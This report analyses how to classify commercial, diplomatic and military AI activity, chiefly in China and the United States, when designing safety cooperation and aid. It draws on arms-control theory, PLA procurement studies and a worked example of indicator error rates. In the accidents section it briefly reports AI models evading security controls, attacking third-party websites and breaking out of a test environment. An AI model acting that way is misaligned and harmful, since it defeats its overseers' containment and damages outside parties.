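# Separating commercial, diplomatic and military AI when designing safety cooperation and capacity-building

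## What countries do with AI and which risks follow

In safety cooperation on artificial intelligence (AI), governments, companies or researchers in different countries try to keep AI systems from doing harm. Capacity-building provides training, tools, funding or infrastructure to help a country use and govern AI. Both become difficult when the partner is also a rival, or when a recipient might pass what it receives to its army or secret police. One remedy is to divide a country's AI work into categories and help with only some of them. Whether this works depends on how the work is divided and whether those divisions separate the more dangerous work from the less dangerous.

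A country's work with AI can be divided simply into three activity domains. Commercial activity covers developing and selling AI products, whoever the customer is. Diplomatic activity covers proposals for international rules, declarations between governments, and offers of training and aid. Military activity covers what armed forces buy, build and use, from office software to targeting systems.

### Who does what in China and the United States

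In China, companies do most of the commercial AI work. DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Zhipu (which also trades as Z.AI) and the internet groups Alibaba and Tencent all train large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots. Many of their models have open weights, which means anyone may download the numbers that determine how the model responds, run it on private machines and alter it. According to *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026), American firms have used these models for customer assistance, coding and inventory. They include the home-rental company Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash and the owner of the coding platform Cursor.

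The Chinese state that regulates these companies is less unified than outsiders often suppose. According to Qiao-Franco and van Beek (2025), in *China's Strategy for Global AI Governance*, the State Council, the country's cabinet, issues broad plans resembling wish lists and leaves the ministries to turn them into rules. The Cyberspace Administration of China, which oversees online content, has the most influence and wrote the rules on recommendation algorithms and on synthetic images and video. The science ministry supervises research, and the industry ministry industrial uses. Those two ministries tend to favour looser controls than the Cyberspace Administration does, and the balance of influence between the two sides shifts with the economy and foreign competition. Companies also take part. Alibaba Cloud and Huawei helped to launch a committee on AI security that began work under the Cyberspace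 Administration in October 2023.

China's AI diplomacy centres on the Global AI Governance Initiative, a statement of principles that President Xi Jinping presented in October 2023 and the Ministry of Foreign Affairs published. The Initiative guided a Chinese resolution on AI capacity-building, which the UN General Assembly adopted in July 2024. A technical standard can also serve both diplomacy and domestic regulation. In September 2024, a committee that normally writes cybersecurity standards for Chinese engineers published a safety framework to add substance to the Initiative. Qiao-Franco and van Beek take its publication in English as a sign that the committee had foreign readers in mind.

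The military actor is the People's Liberation Army (PLA). Its phrase "intelligent warfare" covers the use of AI in command, targeting, logistics and weapons, as the Greek newspaper Ta Nea explained in *Κίνα* (2026), its account of a report by a commission that advises the US Congress. What the PLA does today looks more modest than the phrase. In *中 연구진 "중국 군사용 AI, 외국에 비해 성능 크게 떨어져"*, the South Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo relayed the judgement of Chinese military researchers that the force's AI models mostly answer questions and generate text, and that offensive uses in combat remain exploratory. The same article has a counterexample: Chinese state television had shown an air force system that helps to select targets, allocate firepower and order the attacks in large exercises. (The researchers were arguing for more investment, which gave them some reason to paint the present as bleak.)

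Military officials also do diplomacy. At the 2026 Xiangshan Forum, a defence conference in Beijing, China's defence minister, Dong Jun, called on governments to assess AI risks, share experience and set rules. He pledged more cooperation on equipment with countries that need it, according to Business Standard's *China Defence Minister Dong Jun urges nations to step up AI oversight*.

The American counterparts are these:

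- **Commercial:** OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI develop and sell models. The Commerce Department controls exports; in November 2026 it announced a rule to stop Chinese companies from using advanced AI chips remotely, as Mint reported in *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*.
- **Diplomatic:** The United States leads a political declaration on responsible military use of AI, which 58 countries had endorsed by the count of Brundage and Werner (2025), in *America First Meets Safety First*. Here too the instrument is diplomatic and its subject is military.
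- **Military:** The Department of Defense, which now also calls itself the Department of War, buys much of its advanced AI from the commercial laboratories. In July 2025 four of them signed contracts worth up to $200 million each, according to Harris and Cho, in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, an analysis for the Congressional Research Service.

### Five kinds of harm

It helps to list risk domains, meaning kinds of harm, separately from activities, because a list of activities does not cover what could go wrong.

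An accident is unintended harm that occurs when a system fails or acts outside its instructions. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI reported that their models had evaded security controls and attacked third-party websites, according to Ding and Anderson's *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*. Moonshot's model Kimi K3 broke out of a test environment at the British government's AI Security Institute but did not attack other companies' sites.

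Misuse is deliberate harm by criminals or terrorists. According to Ding and Anderson, the security company CrowdStrike found that hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries. Brundage and Werner give a more serious example, in which someone adapts a language model to biochemistry and uses it to design a new pathogen.

Military escalation is the risk that AI makes a clash between states more likely or harder to stop. The American and Chinese presidents addressed this risk in November 2024, when they agreed that humans would keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons.

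Repression is a government's use of AI to watch, censor or punish its own people. It is a worry in the United States as well as in China. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans.

A country loses economic position when its firms lose markets or when it comes to depend on a supplier it does not trust. Two committees of the US House of Representatives see this danger in Chinese open-weight models. Their joint report (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026) compares the models to Huawei's network equipment, which American carriers bought because it was cheap and which Congress later paid billions to remove. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) reports that in August 2026, 60 per cent of the American traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to different models, went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese.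 American models can cost up to 30 times as much for the same quantity of text. For China, the dangerous dependence is on American technology. Qiao-Franco and van Beek trace American restrictions on chip sales back to 2015 and describe escaping technological isolation as a practical goal of Chinese foreign policy.

Governments differ on which risks they include. The Chinese word *anquan*, which Xi uses in his speeches on AI, means both "safety" and "security", so it covers national security as well as whether a machine works properly. Chinese rules on synthetic content target threats to public order, and a foreign critic would consider some of what a Chinese regulator calls harm prevention to be repression. Two governments that sign a text on "AI safety" may therefore have different risks in mind.

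Analysts also fail to separate the risks. The House committees discuss commercial dependence, hacking and hidden flaws in model behaviour as parts of one problem. Uren finds the passages on security "a bit handwavy", since any AI system may have flaws that are hard to detect, and thinks the bigger risk is that American laboratories cannot compete on price. His criticism is fair but incomplete, because the committees have firmer evidence on misuse. They cite public reports that an attacker broke into several large South Korean banks with a Chinese-made tool running on a DeepSeek model. Dependence and misuse call for different remedies. A cheaper American open-weight model would reduce dependence but would not protect the banks, because attackers could download it too.

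Qian makes the broader argument, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, that Americans group many areas into one "AI race" with China and treat Chinese strength in any of them as evidence that China is catching up, even though several have little bearing on progress at the technical frontier.

### The grid

The grid has fifteen cells, each pairing an activity with a risk. Entries in italics are invented examples, and the others refer to events or systems described above. A dash marks a weak connection.

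| | Accident | Misuse | Military escalation | Repression | Loss of economic position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Commercial** | Models under test attack outside websites | Hackers run a downloaded model against targets in 14 countries | *A company's runaway software agent enters a foreign ministry's network, and the ministry takes it for an attack* | *Police use a purchased face-recognition system to follow protesters* | American firms rely on Chinese models, Chinese firms on American chips |
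| **Diplomatic** | – | – | *Two governments trust a pledge on military AI that neither can check* | *A foreign-funded course teaches officials to filter political speech* | *Free training ties a ministry to one country's suppliers* |
| **Military** | *A supply-planning model sends spare parts to the wrong depot* | *Thieves steal an attack tool from a military cyber unit* | Air force software proposes targets and the order of attack | *An army turns its intelligence software on its own citizens* | – |

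Each risk spans more than one category of use. Accidents with effects across borders have so far come to light in commercial laboratories, and a safety agreement that covered only armed forces would miss them. A military label is also weak evidence of danger. A model that drafts memos or schedules deliveries for the PLA carries little risk of escalation, and certainly less than the PLA's strike-planning system. But supply software becomes part of a crisis if it starts directing ammunition towards a border. The risk depends on how a system is being used at the time, which outsiders usually can't tell because they see only the product.

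### Four ways to classify the same system

Often one cannot tell which row of the grid an activity belongs in, because so much of AI is dual use, meaning it has both civilian and military applications. A language model that helps a bank find flaws in its software can also help an intruder find them. Brundage and Werner add that competition and cooperation are also hard to separate because a single event can bear on both. When DeepSeek released its R1 model in early 2025, President Trump called it a wake-up call for American industry and, in the same remarks, welcomed the savings it might bring.

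Officials can classify an AI system by its actor (who makes or runs it), its technology (what it can do), its buyer (who receives it) or its effect (what follows from its use). In easy cases, all four criteria lead to the same classification. For example, a missile guidance program that a state arsenal writes for an air force is military by all four. The following three cases are harder.

An openly released DeepSeek or Zhipu model is commercial if classified by actor, since a company made it to win customers. Some American officials would dispute this. The House committees point to state investment funds and state-owned shareholders behind the leading developers, and Zhipu is on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's register of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American goods. The model is dual use if classified by technology, and it has no clear class by buyer because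 nobody needs to buy it. DoorDash uses the same model families that appear in PLA purchasing notices, one of which specified DeepSeek for a cyber training facility, as IANS reported in *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026).

If AI is classified by its effect, a model's category depends on who downloads it and what they do with it, which the developer has little control over once the weights are public. The developer can still decide what to release. Ding and Anderson report that Tencent and Moonshot cut back the offensive cyber abilities of recent models, and that Alibaba withheld the weights of its latest flagship. China's Ministry of Commerce has proposed an export ban on AI tools able to attack critical infrastructure, government networks or military targets. The draft classifies tools by what they can do, regardless of who made them.

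Keeping a model's weights closed does not prevent military use either. Reuters reviewed more than 80 Chinese papers and patents and found that military researchers had trained defence systems on the outputs of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026). These American companies did not intend to supply the PLA, so classifying their models by actor or intended buyer would have labelled them commercial and missed the military use.

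Suppose a company sells a foreign city a network of cameras with software that recognises faces and number plates. The actor is a company, so the sale is commercial, and it is also aid if the seller's government lends the money. The technology resembles equipment that collects road tolls and finds missing children. The buyer is civilian, whether the contract goes to the transport office or the police. A military exclusion, which keeps military uses outside a civilian law or programme, would therefore not apply to the sale.

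Only a classification based on effect can identify repression. The effect of a city surveillance system depends on who may search the recordings, how long the city keeps them and whether a court will hear a complaint, which nobody can tell from the product alone. The same system might help one city recover stolen cars and another identify everyone who attended a rally. A mayor with a crime problem may regard the purchase as ordinary public business and resent a foreign government that treats it as a strategic event. All of this would also apply if the seller were American.

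**A frontier laboratory with a defence contract.** Anthropic is a frontier laboratory, one of the companies that train the most capable models. In June 2024 it described itself as the first to put such models on the US government's classified networks. It is overwhelmingly a commercial firm when classified by actor, since the $200 million ceiling on its defence contract was less than 0.5% of the $47 billion in annualised revenue it announced in May 2026. Its technology, the Claude models, is general-purpose. Part of the work was plainly military when classified by buyer, since Harris and Cho list intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations among the reported uses.

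The Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed over what Anthropic's models could be used to do. The Pentagon wanted them for "all lawful uses", as MeriTalk put it in *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. Anthropic asked to exclude fully autonomous weapons, for which it judged current models too unreliable, and mass domestic surveillance. Talks failed, and in early 2026 the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk under two laws.

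Two courts then reached opposite results on the same facts. In August a district court struck down the designation made under one law, and in September a federal appeals court upheld the designation made under another. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the law before the district court required a bad motive on the supplier's part, and the court found none. The appeals court read its statute as requiring only that the product could endanger operations, for instance by refusing a task at a critical moment, whatever the developer intended. One judge dissented and would have required malice there as well. Anthropic has challenged the ruling (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026).

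So one court can find a firm harmless because it looks at the firm's intentions, while another finds it a security risk because it looks at the product's possible effects, without either misreading the facts. The Commerce Department applied a third test in June 2026, when it barred foreign nationals from using two of Anthropic's newest models for 18 days. The order covered people with no military role, and Anthropic complied by switching the models off for everyone.

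### What cooperation and aid consist of

Technical safety cooperation is joint or parallel work on methods for testing AI systems, making them reliable and checking claims about them. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) divides cooperation into coordination, in which parties acknowledge shared views or pursue a common goal separately, and collaboration, in which they do the work together. Its example of coordination is a statement from the 2024 Seoul summit, in which ministers from 27 countries and the European Union affirmed common aims without undertaking any joint project. For collaboration, it cites a testing exercise that the American and British AI safety institutes ran together. Scholars do not use these terms consistently, as Bucknall and colleagues acknowledge, but the distinction matters for rivals. Two governments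 can each test their own models for the same dangerous ability and announce that they have done so, but if their engineers share a test environment, each side may learn a good deal about the other's systems.

Safety research can also make AI systems more capable, a side effect called a capability externality. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method in which people rate a model's answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. Developers can use it to make models behave better, but it also makes them more useful, and a rival would welcome both results.

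Capacity-building is similarly hard to limit to its intended use. A data centre that a donor funds for public health can also be used to train a surveillance model, whereas a course that teaches regulators to audit hospitals' diagnostic software is hard to repurpose. Most of what countries ask for, such as language data, engineering scholarships and access to models, falls between these two in how easily it can be repurposed. Recipients have reason to distrust a donor who offers only the course, because they want to build their own AI industry as well as supervise other people's.

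Which activities a safety agreement or aid programme should cover depends largely on how those activities are classified. An agreement that admitted only laboratories without military ties would exclude Anthropic during its Pentagon contract. It would also exclude Zhipu, which the United States says has such ties. Yet the other side would badly want to know about an accident at either company. An agreement based on effects would cover a runaway system regardless of who built it, but the two governments would first have to agree on what counts as harm and then find a way to learn that it had happened.

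## How analysts tell civilian from military AI work

Long before AI, governments had trouble telling military from civilian uses of rockets, reactors and aircraft, and some of those technologies proved much easier to limit by treaty than others. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) try to explain why in *Dual Use Deception*. Every modern arms control agreement limits something that has a civilian counterpart, so dual use alone does not rule out agreement. They argue that the prospects for agreement depend on how a technology is dual use, which they break down into two properties.

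Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell a technology's military use from its civilian use. It depends on whether the military version looks different, whether developing it takes different equipment, whether armed forces deploy it in recognisable ways, and how quickly someone could convert the civilian version. A battleship has heavy guns and armour that cargo ships lack, so a photograph of the shipyard is usually enough to tell which is being built. But a small military drone may be the same model that farmers fly over their fields. When distinguishability is low, a government has to monitor its partner more closely to detect cheating.

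Integration is how deeply a technology is embedded in both the armed forces and the civilian economy. It rises as the technology performs more tasks and as each unit gets cheaper. When integration is high, monitoring exposes more secrets. Suppose two countries ban armed drones and let each other's inspectors into commercial drone factories. The inspectors would learn whether the factories make armed drones, but they would also see the power systems that give a company its commercial advantage and the production lines that an army would rely on in a war.

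Governments can accept close inspection of a technology whose military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart if it is little used elsewhere, because inspectors won't see much else. If a technology is widespread, they can do without inspection as long as satellites and spies can recognise the military version. When a technology is both hard to distinguish and widespread, an agreement needs close inspection, but inspectors would see more than either side can safely reveal. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination the "dead zone".

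| | Low integration | High integration |
|---|---|---|
| **High distinguishability** | Few obstacles to agreement. Example: long-range missiles since 1970 (2 cases) | Inspection would expose secrets, but is often unnecessary. Example: warships (16 cases) |
| **Low distinguishability** | Close inspection is necessary, and governments can tolerate it. Example: nuclear technology (6 cases) | The dead zone. Examples: cyber weapons, drones since 2006 (5 cases) |

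The case counts come from a dataset of 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or weapons platforms since the industrial revolution. Some technologies changed so much that Vaynman and Volpe divided them into periods, which gives 29 cases. For each case they wrote a short history and scored distinguishability as high or low. They scored integration separately for the military and civilian sides. They then looked at whether governments had tried to agree on limits, what monitoring any agreement contained, and whether negotiators had worried about cheating or exposure.

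The results mostly fit the theory. Governments reached an agreement in only one of the five dead-zone cases, biological weapons, and that convention has serious verification problems. In eight of the sixteen cases where the technology was widespread but recognisable, governments reached agreements without cooperative monitoring.

Drones show that a technology can move from one category to another. Until 2006 they were almost exclusively military, and governments agreed to restrict exports of the larger ones. That year the American aviation regulator issued its first commercial drone licence, and cheap civilian models followed. By 2012 the old export limits covered only 7 per cent of drone systems, and proposals for new limits failed.

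The dataset has weaknesses. Vaynman and Volpe scored the cases for their own theory, they used a scale with only two values, and five cases are not many. In some other cases, which they mark as neutral, governments had little reason to want a treaty, so the lack of one is not evidence about technology. They also claim only that the two properties matter when politics and the balance of power are held equal.

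### Where AI falls in the scheme

AI is not among the 24 technologies in the dataset, which leaves out components, enabling technologies and means of production because they cannot be used directly against an enemy. In an appendix, Vaynman and Volpe briefly score some of the excluded technologies, and they rate both semiconductors and high-performance computers as hard to distinguish and highly integrated. They kept these out of the main results partly because governments had never seriously tried to limit them, so counting them as failures would have overstated the support for the theory. Their conclusion that military AI belongs in the dead zone is therefore a prediction, based on the argument that any sign of military use would be hidden in a system's code and that a government would refuse to show the code for fear of revealing how its other systems work.

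Inspecting a trained model may not show whether its use is civilian or military. Two copies of the same language model, one in a hospital and one in an army headquarters, are identical files. Converting the civilian copy may take no more than new instructions or some extra training on military documents. Specialised software is easier to recognise, because a program that matches missiles to targets has few civilian uses, but outsiders rarely get to inspect it.

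Training clusters, the industrial-scale installations of linked chips on which developers train large models, are a harder case. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, applies the two properties to them and places them somewhere between missile silos and biotechnology, where the same vat may produce beer, vaccines or a biological weapon. A cluster is hard to hide because it draws a great deal of power, needs cooling and depends on chips from a few suppliers. But the same cluster may serve academic research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes. To learn whether a training run broke an agreed limit, a monitor might need an inventory of the chips, their connections, the network traffic and details of the computation. The monitor could also use this information to work out how fast a country can mobilise computing power and which buildings are used for national-security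 work.

Daley expects the two problems to feed each other. A government that fears espionage will restrict access, which leaves doubt about compliance, and opponents of the agreement at home will then use the doubt to demand more intrusive inspection. His example is an agreement to declare large training runs in advance, which asks less than a ban. Even so, he regards it as an open question whether monitoring could confirm compliance without giving away secrets to a hostile state. (Research on such methods comes up later, with the other technical work that rivals might share.)

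*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) and similar proposals are more optimistic because they compare chips to nuclear material. The paper lists four similarities: both are dual use, expensive, countable and made by a concentrated supply chain. These similarities help a monitor find and count chips, but they don't help much with finding out what the chips are doing. The comparison is weakest on integration, because an inspector in a data centre might learn about the rest of a country's armed forces and economy, which an inspector in a nuclear plant learns little about.

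*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) suggests limiting computing power only for military AI systems, so that civilian innovation can continue. This would avoid much of the economic cost, but it works only if monitors can identify the military systems, and a government that wanted to cheat could train a military model in a civilian data centre. Vaynman and Volpe suggest that governments might instead agree on rules for their behaviour and watch for the effects of actions. Such rules are easier to check, but a violation can be discovered only after the damage is done.

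### What the contract records contain

Analysts who can't inspect a system look for public information about its developer or buyer, usually in contract awards, requests for proposals, ownership records, patents, university affiliations and sanctions lists. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, has done much of this work on China.

CSET's first large study of the subject, *Harnessed Lightning*, appeared in 2021 and is now mainly of historical interest. It reported that the PLA was investing in autonomous undersea vehicles, information operations and radar systems able to jam American sensors. It also reported that the PLA was buying ready-made commercial technology from private Chinese companies and from abroad, helped by military-civil fusion, China's policy of making civilian technology and firms serve the armed forces and vice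 versa.

*Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) examined who won the PLA's AI-related contracts. The researchers used keyword searches and a language model to find 2,857 notices of contracts awarded between January 2023 and December 2024 in a much larger body of procurement documents, and they checked a sample by hand. The notices listed 3,789 bidders, of which 1,560 won at least one contract. The study then focused on the 338 organisations that won at least two, sorting them into state-owned enterprises, research institutions and "nontraditional vendors", meaning companies that do not themselves report state ownership.

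Nontraditional vendors made up 243 of the 338 and won 764 contracts, more than either of the other groups. Two-thirds of them were founded after 2010. State-owned enterprises earned much more, winning $242.9 million in contracts with a published price, against $100.8 million for the nontraditional vendors and $43.4 million for the research institutions. Their average contract was more than four times as large as the vendors'. Among the state-owned enterprises, China Electronics Technology Group, a defence conglomerate, won the most contracts, with 90. Whether private or state firms look like the PLA's main AI suppliers therefore depends on whether one counts contracts or their value.

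*China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examined more than 9,000 PLA requests for proposals from the same two years, concentrating on command, communications, cyber operations, surveillance and targeting. One request was for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over more than 200 miles. Others asked for software to detect ships and submarines, recognise people by their gait, produce deepfakes or predict political unrest from news and social media. None of the requests was for a major weapons system. Most had small budgets, and deadlines of three to six months were common, which suggests experiments and prototypes.

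The other indicators have their own problems, and CSET's data make it possible to check some of them.

**Ownership.** iFlytek Digital, a speech-recognition company, won 20 contracts, the most of any nontraditional vendor. It was a subsidiary of the AI company iFlytek until 2021, when iFlytek reportedly sold its shares to new owners who turned out to be iFlytek executives. iFlytek has links to the Chinese Academy of Sciences, a state body. McFaul and colleagues still had to count iFlytek Digital as nontraditional because it reports no state owner. They expect many other vendors also have indirect or hidden ties to the state.

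**University affiliation.** Seven Chinese universities, known as the Seven Sons of National Defence, have close ties to the arms industry, and together they won 114 military contracts. It is harder to tell which other universities do military work. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank, publishes a tracker that rates Chinese universities by risk. Of the 51 universities that won at least two contracts, the tracker rated 29 as high or very high risk and 14 as medium or low, and did not list the other eight. An analyst who looked only for universities rated high or very high risk would have missed 22 of the 51, or 43 per cent. East China Normal University, which was rated low risk, won five contracts, including one for software that helps unmanned vehicles navigate.

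The Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation holds patents on drone clustering and air combat algorithms. These patents are good evidence of what its researchers work on, but they don't show that anyone has built the inventions or that the PLA has bought them.

Most of the nontraditional vendors and research institutions in the CSET data are not under US sanctions, so absence from a sanctions list is weak evidence that an organization is civilian. Presence on a list is also ambiguous. iFlytek, which has been on the Entity List since 2019, helped build surveillance systems in Xinjiang and Tibet, work that is more repressive than military.

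### What published tenders cannot show

Both CSET datasets leave out secret purchases, which probably include some of the most important ones. They may also overstate the role of new suppliers. Probasco and colleagues think the PLA publishes requests partly to reach companies outside the traditional defence industry. If so, published notices will include a higher proportion of newcomers than all PLA purchases do, and the figure of 243 out of 338 vendors does not show their share of all military AI suppliers. CSET also did not classify the 1,222 organisations that won only one contract each.

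The broad definition of "AI-related" covers systems that may use AI, hardware that may support it, and the collection, processing or labelling of data. A notice for an office tool counts the same as one for a targeting aid. Many requests are too vague to classify by purpose, so the 2026 study does not count them that way. In one case, the researchers could not tell whether the phone users the PLA wanted to monitor were its own staff or members of the public.

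A request also shows only that someone wanted a system. Probasco and colleagues do not know whether the bidders produced anything that worked, or whether any unit adopted it. An award notice adds the supplier and often a price, but it does not show how well the system performed. The notices are also incomplete evidence of competition, because they name only the three strongest bidders. A firm that regularly came fourth would not appear as a loser, so the similar win rates of nontraditional vendors (61 per cent) and state firms (63 per cent) may not reflect a fair contest.

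Other researchers cannot easily check the 2026 study either. The requests are no longer online, and the study omits references to individual documents because they are sensitive.

### Military-civil fusion as a claim about integration

American officials often cite military-civil fusion as a reason to treat Chinese companies as military, regardless of what their contracts show. The policy dates back to 1978, when Deng Xiaoping began encouraging military manufacturers to make civilian goods. Hu Jintao introduced the present term in 2007, and Xi Jinping made fusion a national strategy. It is meant to let the PLA draw on civilian technology, talent and money, and to open military procurement to companies that the state defence conglomerates had kept out.

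In *Myths and Realities of China's Military-Civil Fusion Strategy* (2021), written for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Elsa Kania and Lorand Laskai argued that American officials treated military-civil fusion as an achievement when it was still an aim. They found that only a small proportion of private companies took part in defence projects. Many found civilian customers more profitable, and those that wanted military work struggled with licences and secrecy rules. The state had announced more than 35 fusion funds worth $68.5 billion, but some did not spend what they raised, or claimed to have raised more than they had. Kania and Laskai thought Chinese leaders talked so much about fusion because they were frustrated with its progress.

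They also rejected the claim that Chinese law obliges every company to take part. China's party-state does not need a law to make a company hand over technology, they wrote, but in practice the policy appeared to work more through incentives than coercion. They saw some basis for the concern, noting in a shorter article for CNAS (2021) that Chinese companies had several times acquired sensitive technology and secretly passed it to the military. They objected to accusations made on scant evidence, such as the first Trump administration's claim that TikTok, the video platform, was an active participant in fusion.

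Two years later, Kania (2023) told a congressional commission in *The Competitive Challenge of Military-Civil Fusion* that fusion was a consequential part of Beijing's strategy to catch up with and overtake the United States. This is more a change of emphasis than a reversal, since a policy can be important to a government before it has succeeded.

The contract data support part of each position. In 2021 Kania and Laskai described the PLA as largely cut off from China's commercial technology sector. For AI, that now looks out of date, because many young companies sell to the PLA. One of them, Sichuan Tengden, supplied it with a medium-sized combat drone, among the first known cases of a company outside state ownership delivering a complete military system. A former designer at a state aircraft institute founded the company, and two provincial-level governments invested in it. State firms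 still dominate major weapons and win the largest contracts, much as Kania and Laskai described. McFaul and colleagues say it is unclear whether the fusion policy caused the change, because private technology companies were growing quickly in the same years.

These data don't support the stronger claim that nearly every Chinese company serves the military. They list 1,560 contract winners, some of them universities and state conglomerates, but don't show how many other organisations never sold the PLA anything.

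Fusion and integration, in Vaynman and Volpe's sense, also differ, because fusion concerns ties between organisations and integration concerns how widely a technology is used. If fusion succeeds, integration will probably rise and inspections will expose more. But AI can be highly integrated without any fusion, because a company and an army that never deal with each other can use the same model. The next section discusses whether high integration proves a common purpose.

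### Military use of openly released models

Open-weight models are the clearest example of integration without organisational ties. The Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* found DeepSeek's models in PLA procurement and, to a lesser extent, police procurement. Private firms won more of the PLA's contracts for DeepSeek tools than state-owned enterprises did. Military institutions often publish research on how the PLA could use such models, and some pilot projects have begun. Probasco and colleagues also found requests to install DeepSeek models.

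There is good evidence that the PLA wants these models, pays for systems built on them and is trying some of them out. There is much weaker evidence on how well they work or how much commanders rely on them.

Military use of a model is weak evidence about its developer, in China as elsewhere. The Jamestown Foundation thinks that, given China's policy of military-civil fusion, the PLA was always going to deploy DeepSeek's models. That may be true, but the PLA could have done so without the policy, because a contractor can install the published weights for a military customer without asking the developer. Nobody takes the PLA's use of OpenAI's and Anthropic's outputs as a sign that those companies serve it. A direct contract with the military would be much stronger evidence, as would the developer sending engineers to adapt the model for a military unit.

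### The same indicators applied to American laboratories

Suppose an analyst in Beijing used these indicators on American companies. The contract test would mark several of the leading laboratories as military. The ceilings on the four Pentagon contracts of mid-2025 add up to $800 million. All the PLA notices in the 2025 CSET study that gave a price came to $535.5 million over two years. (The comparison is rough, since a ceiling is not spending and the PLA's largest contracts may be secret.)

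An ownership test that flags a Chinese start-up backed by a military-civil fusion fund would also flag an American one backed by In-Q-Tel, the investment fund that serves the US intelligence agencies. A test based on universities' military ties would flag many American campuses, because the Pentagon's research agency has worked with universities and companies for decades, including on work that helped produce the internet and GPS. According to CNAS, Chinese experts regard the United States as the country with the highest level of fusion and have copied parts of its system.

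Sanctions lists give a different result because the Entity List covers foreign organisations, so it cannot include an American laboratory, however much military work that laboratory does. The nearest domestic equivalent, the Pentagon's designation of supply-chain risks, would have misled the analyst in Beijing. Anyone who took it as a sign of danger would have picked out Anthropic, the one laboratory known to have lost its place over limits on military use.

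A test that classifies Chinese firms as military because of their contracts, investors or university ties would classify many American firms the same way. The two systems still differ, since Anthropic could challenge the Pentagon in court, while it is hard to imagine DeepSeek suing the PLA. Kania and Laskai see the rule of law as the part of the American model that China cannot copy under its present system. But Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon also showed that an American company can suffer serious consequences for refusing the military's demands. None of the usual indicators measures whether a company could say no, which is what an outsider would most like to know.

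### How much one indicator proves

Even a fairly accurate indicator can mislead when most companies have nothing to do with the military. As an illustration, suppose a country has 2,000 AI firms, 100 of which supply its armed forces. An indicator such as a tie to a defence university might catch 80 per cent of the suppliers and wrongly flag 10 per cent of the rest.

| | Suppliers | Other firms | Total | Share that are suppliers |
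|---|---|---|---|---|
| All firms | 100 | 1,900 | 2,000 | 5% |
| Flagged by one indicator | 80 | 190 | 270 | 30% |
| Flagged by two independent indicators | 64 | 19 | 83 | 77% |

The indicator flags 270 firms, of which 190, or 70 per cent, supply nothing to the military. It classifies most suppliers and most civilian firms correctly, but there are so many more civilian firms that even a small error rate among them produces more false flags than correct ones. A second indicator of equal quality, applied to the 270 flagged firms, flags 80 per cent of the 80 suppliers and 10 per cent of the 190 others. That leaves 83 firms, of which 64, or 77 per cent, are suppliers.

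The indicator is eight times as likely to flag a supplier as another firm (80 per cent against 10), so each flag multiplies the odds that a firm is a supplier by eight. Those odds start at 1 to 19, rise to 8 to 19 after the first flag and reach 64 to 19 after the second. The result depends just as much on the starting odds. If half of the 2,000 firms were suppliers, a single flag would be right 89 per cent of the time. A flag based on the same university tie is therefore much more likely to be right in a group of drone manufacturers than among AI companies in general.

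Requiring two flags instead of one gives an analyst greater certainty, but it means missing 36 of the 100 suppliers instead of 20. That may be acceptable when the decision is whether to look more closely at a research partnership, but much less so when it is whether to allow the sale of a weapon component.

The jump from 30 to 77 per cent also depends on the indicators being independent. Civilian firms wrongly flagged by the first indicator must be no more likely than other civilian firms to be wrongly flagged by the second, and the same must hold for correct flags among suppliers. If the second indicator instead wrongly flagged half of the 190 civilian firms flagged by the first, 95 of them would remain alongside the 64 suppliers, and only 40 per cent of the firms with two flags would be suppliers. If the second indicator repeated the first, the figure would stay at 30 per cent.

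Real indicators tend to overlap in this way. A large AI company is more likely than a small one to have state investors, patents in sensitive fields and joint laboratories with a leading university, whether or not it sells to the military. A purely civilian firm in Beijing will also show several of the usual signs because of its location. Of the 331 suppliers whose headquarters McFaul and colleagues could locate, 97 were in Beijing, but the city is also home to many of China's top universities and technology companies.

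The sources also draw on one another. Sanctions officials read think-tank reports, think tanks consult sanctions lists, and both may depend on the same procurement notice. A firm may therefore appear in a university tracker, a newspaper investigation and a government list because of a single piece of evidence, so each entry is worth tracing to its original document before counting it.

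## Whether one strategic intent lies behind a country's AI activities

Some analysts see little point in separating the Chinese AI companies that supply the military from those that don't. They believe that China's companies, diplomats and armed forces all work towards one strategic goal. Written out, this single-intent view has three premises and a conclusion:

1. China's leaders have set a common goal for AI.
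2. They are able to direct companies and diplomats towards it.
3. They do direct them towards it.
4. Other governments should therefore judge each activity as part of the whole.

The American Security Project's *Code War* (2023), a think-tank report, comes close to arguing that one strategic intent lies behind all of China's AI activities. It describes a "whole-of-government plan to militarize American technology and expertise" and claims that the Communist Party has given itself the right to take technology from all commercial activity in China. It concludes that American partnerships with China in strategic sectors compromise US security, whether or not the American partners realise it.

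### Goals, powers and orders

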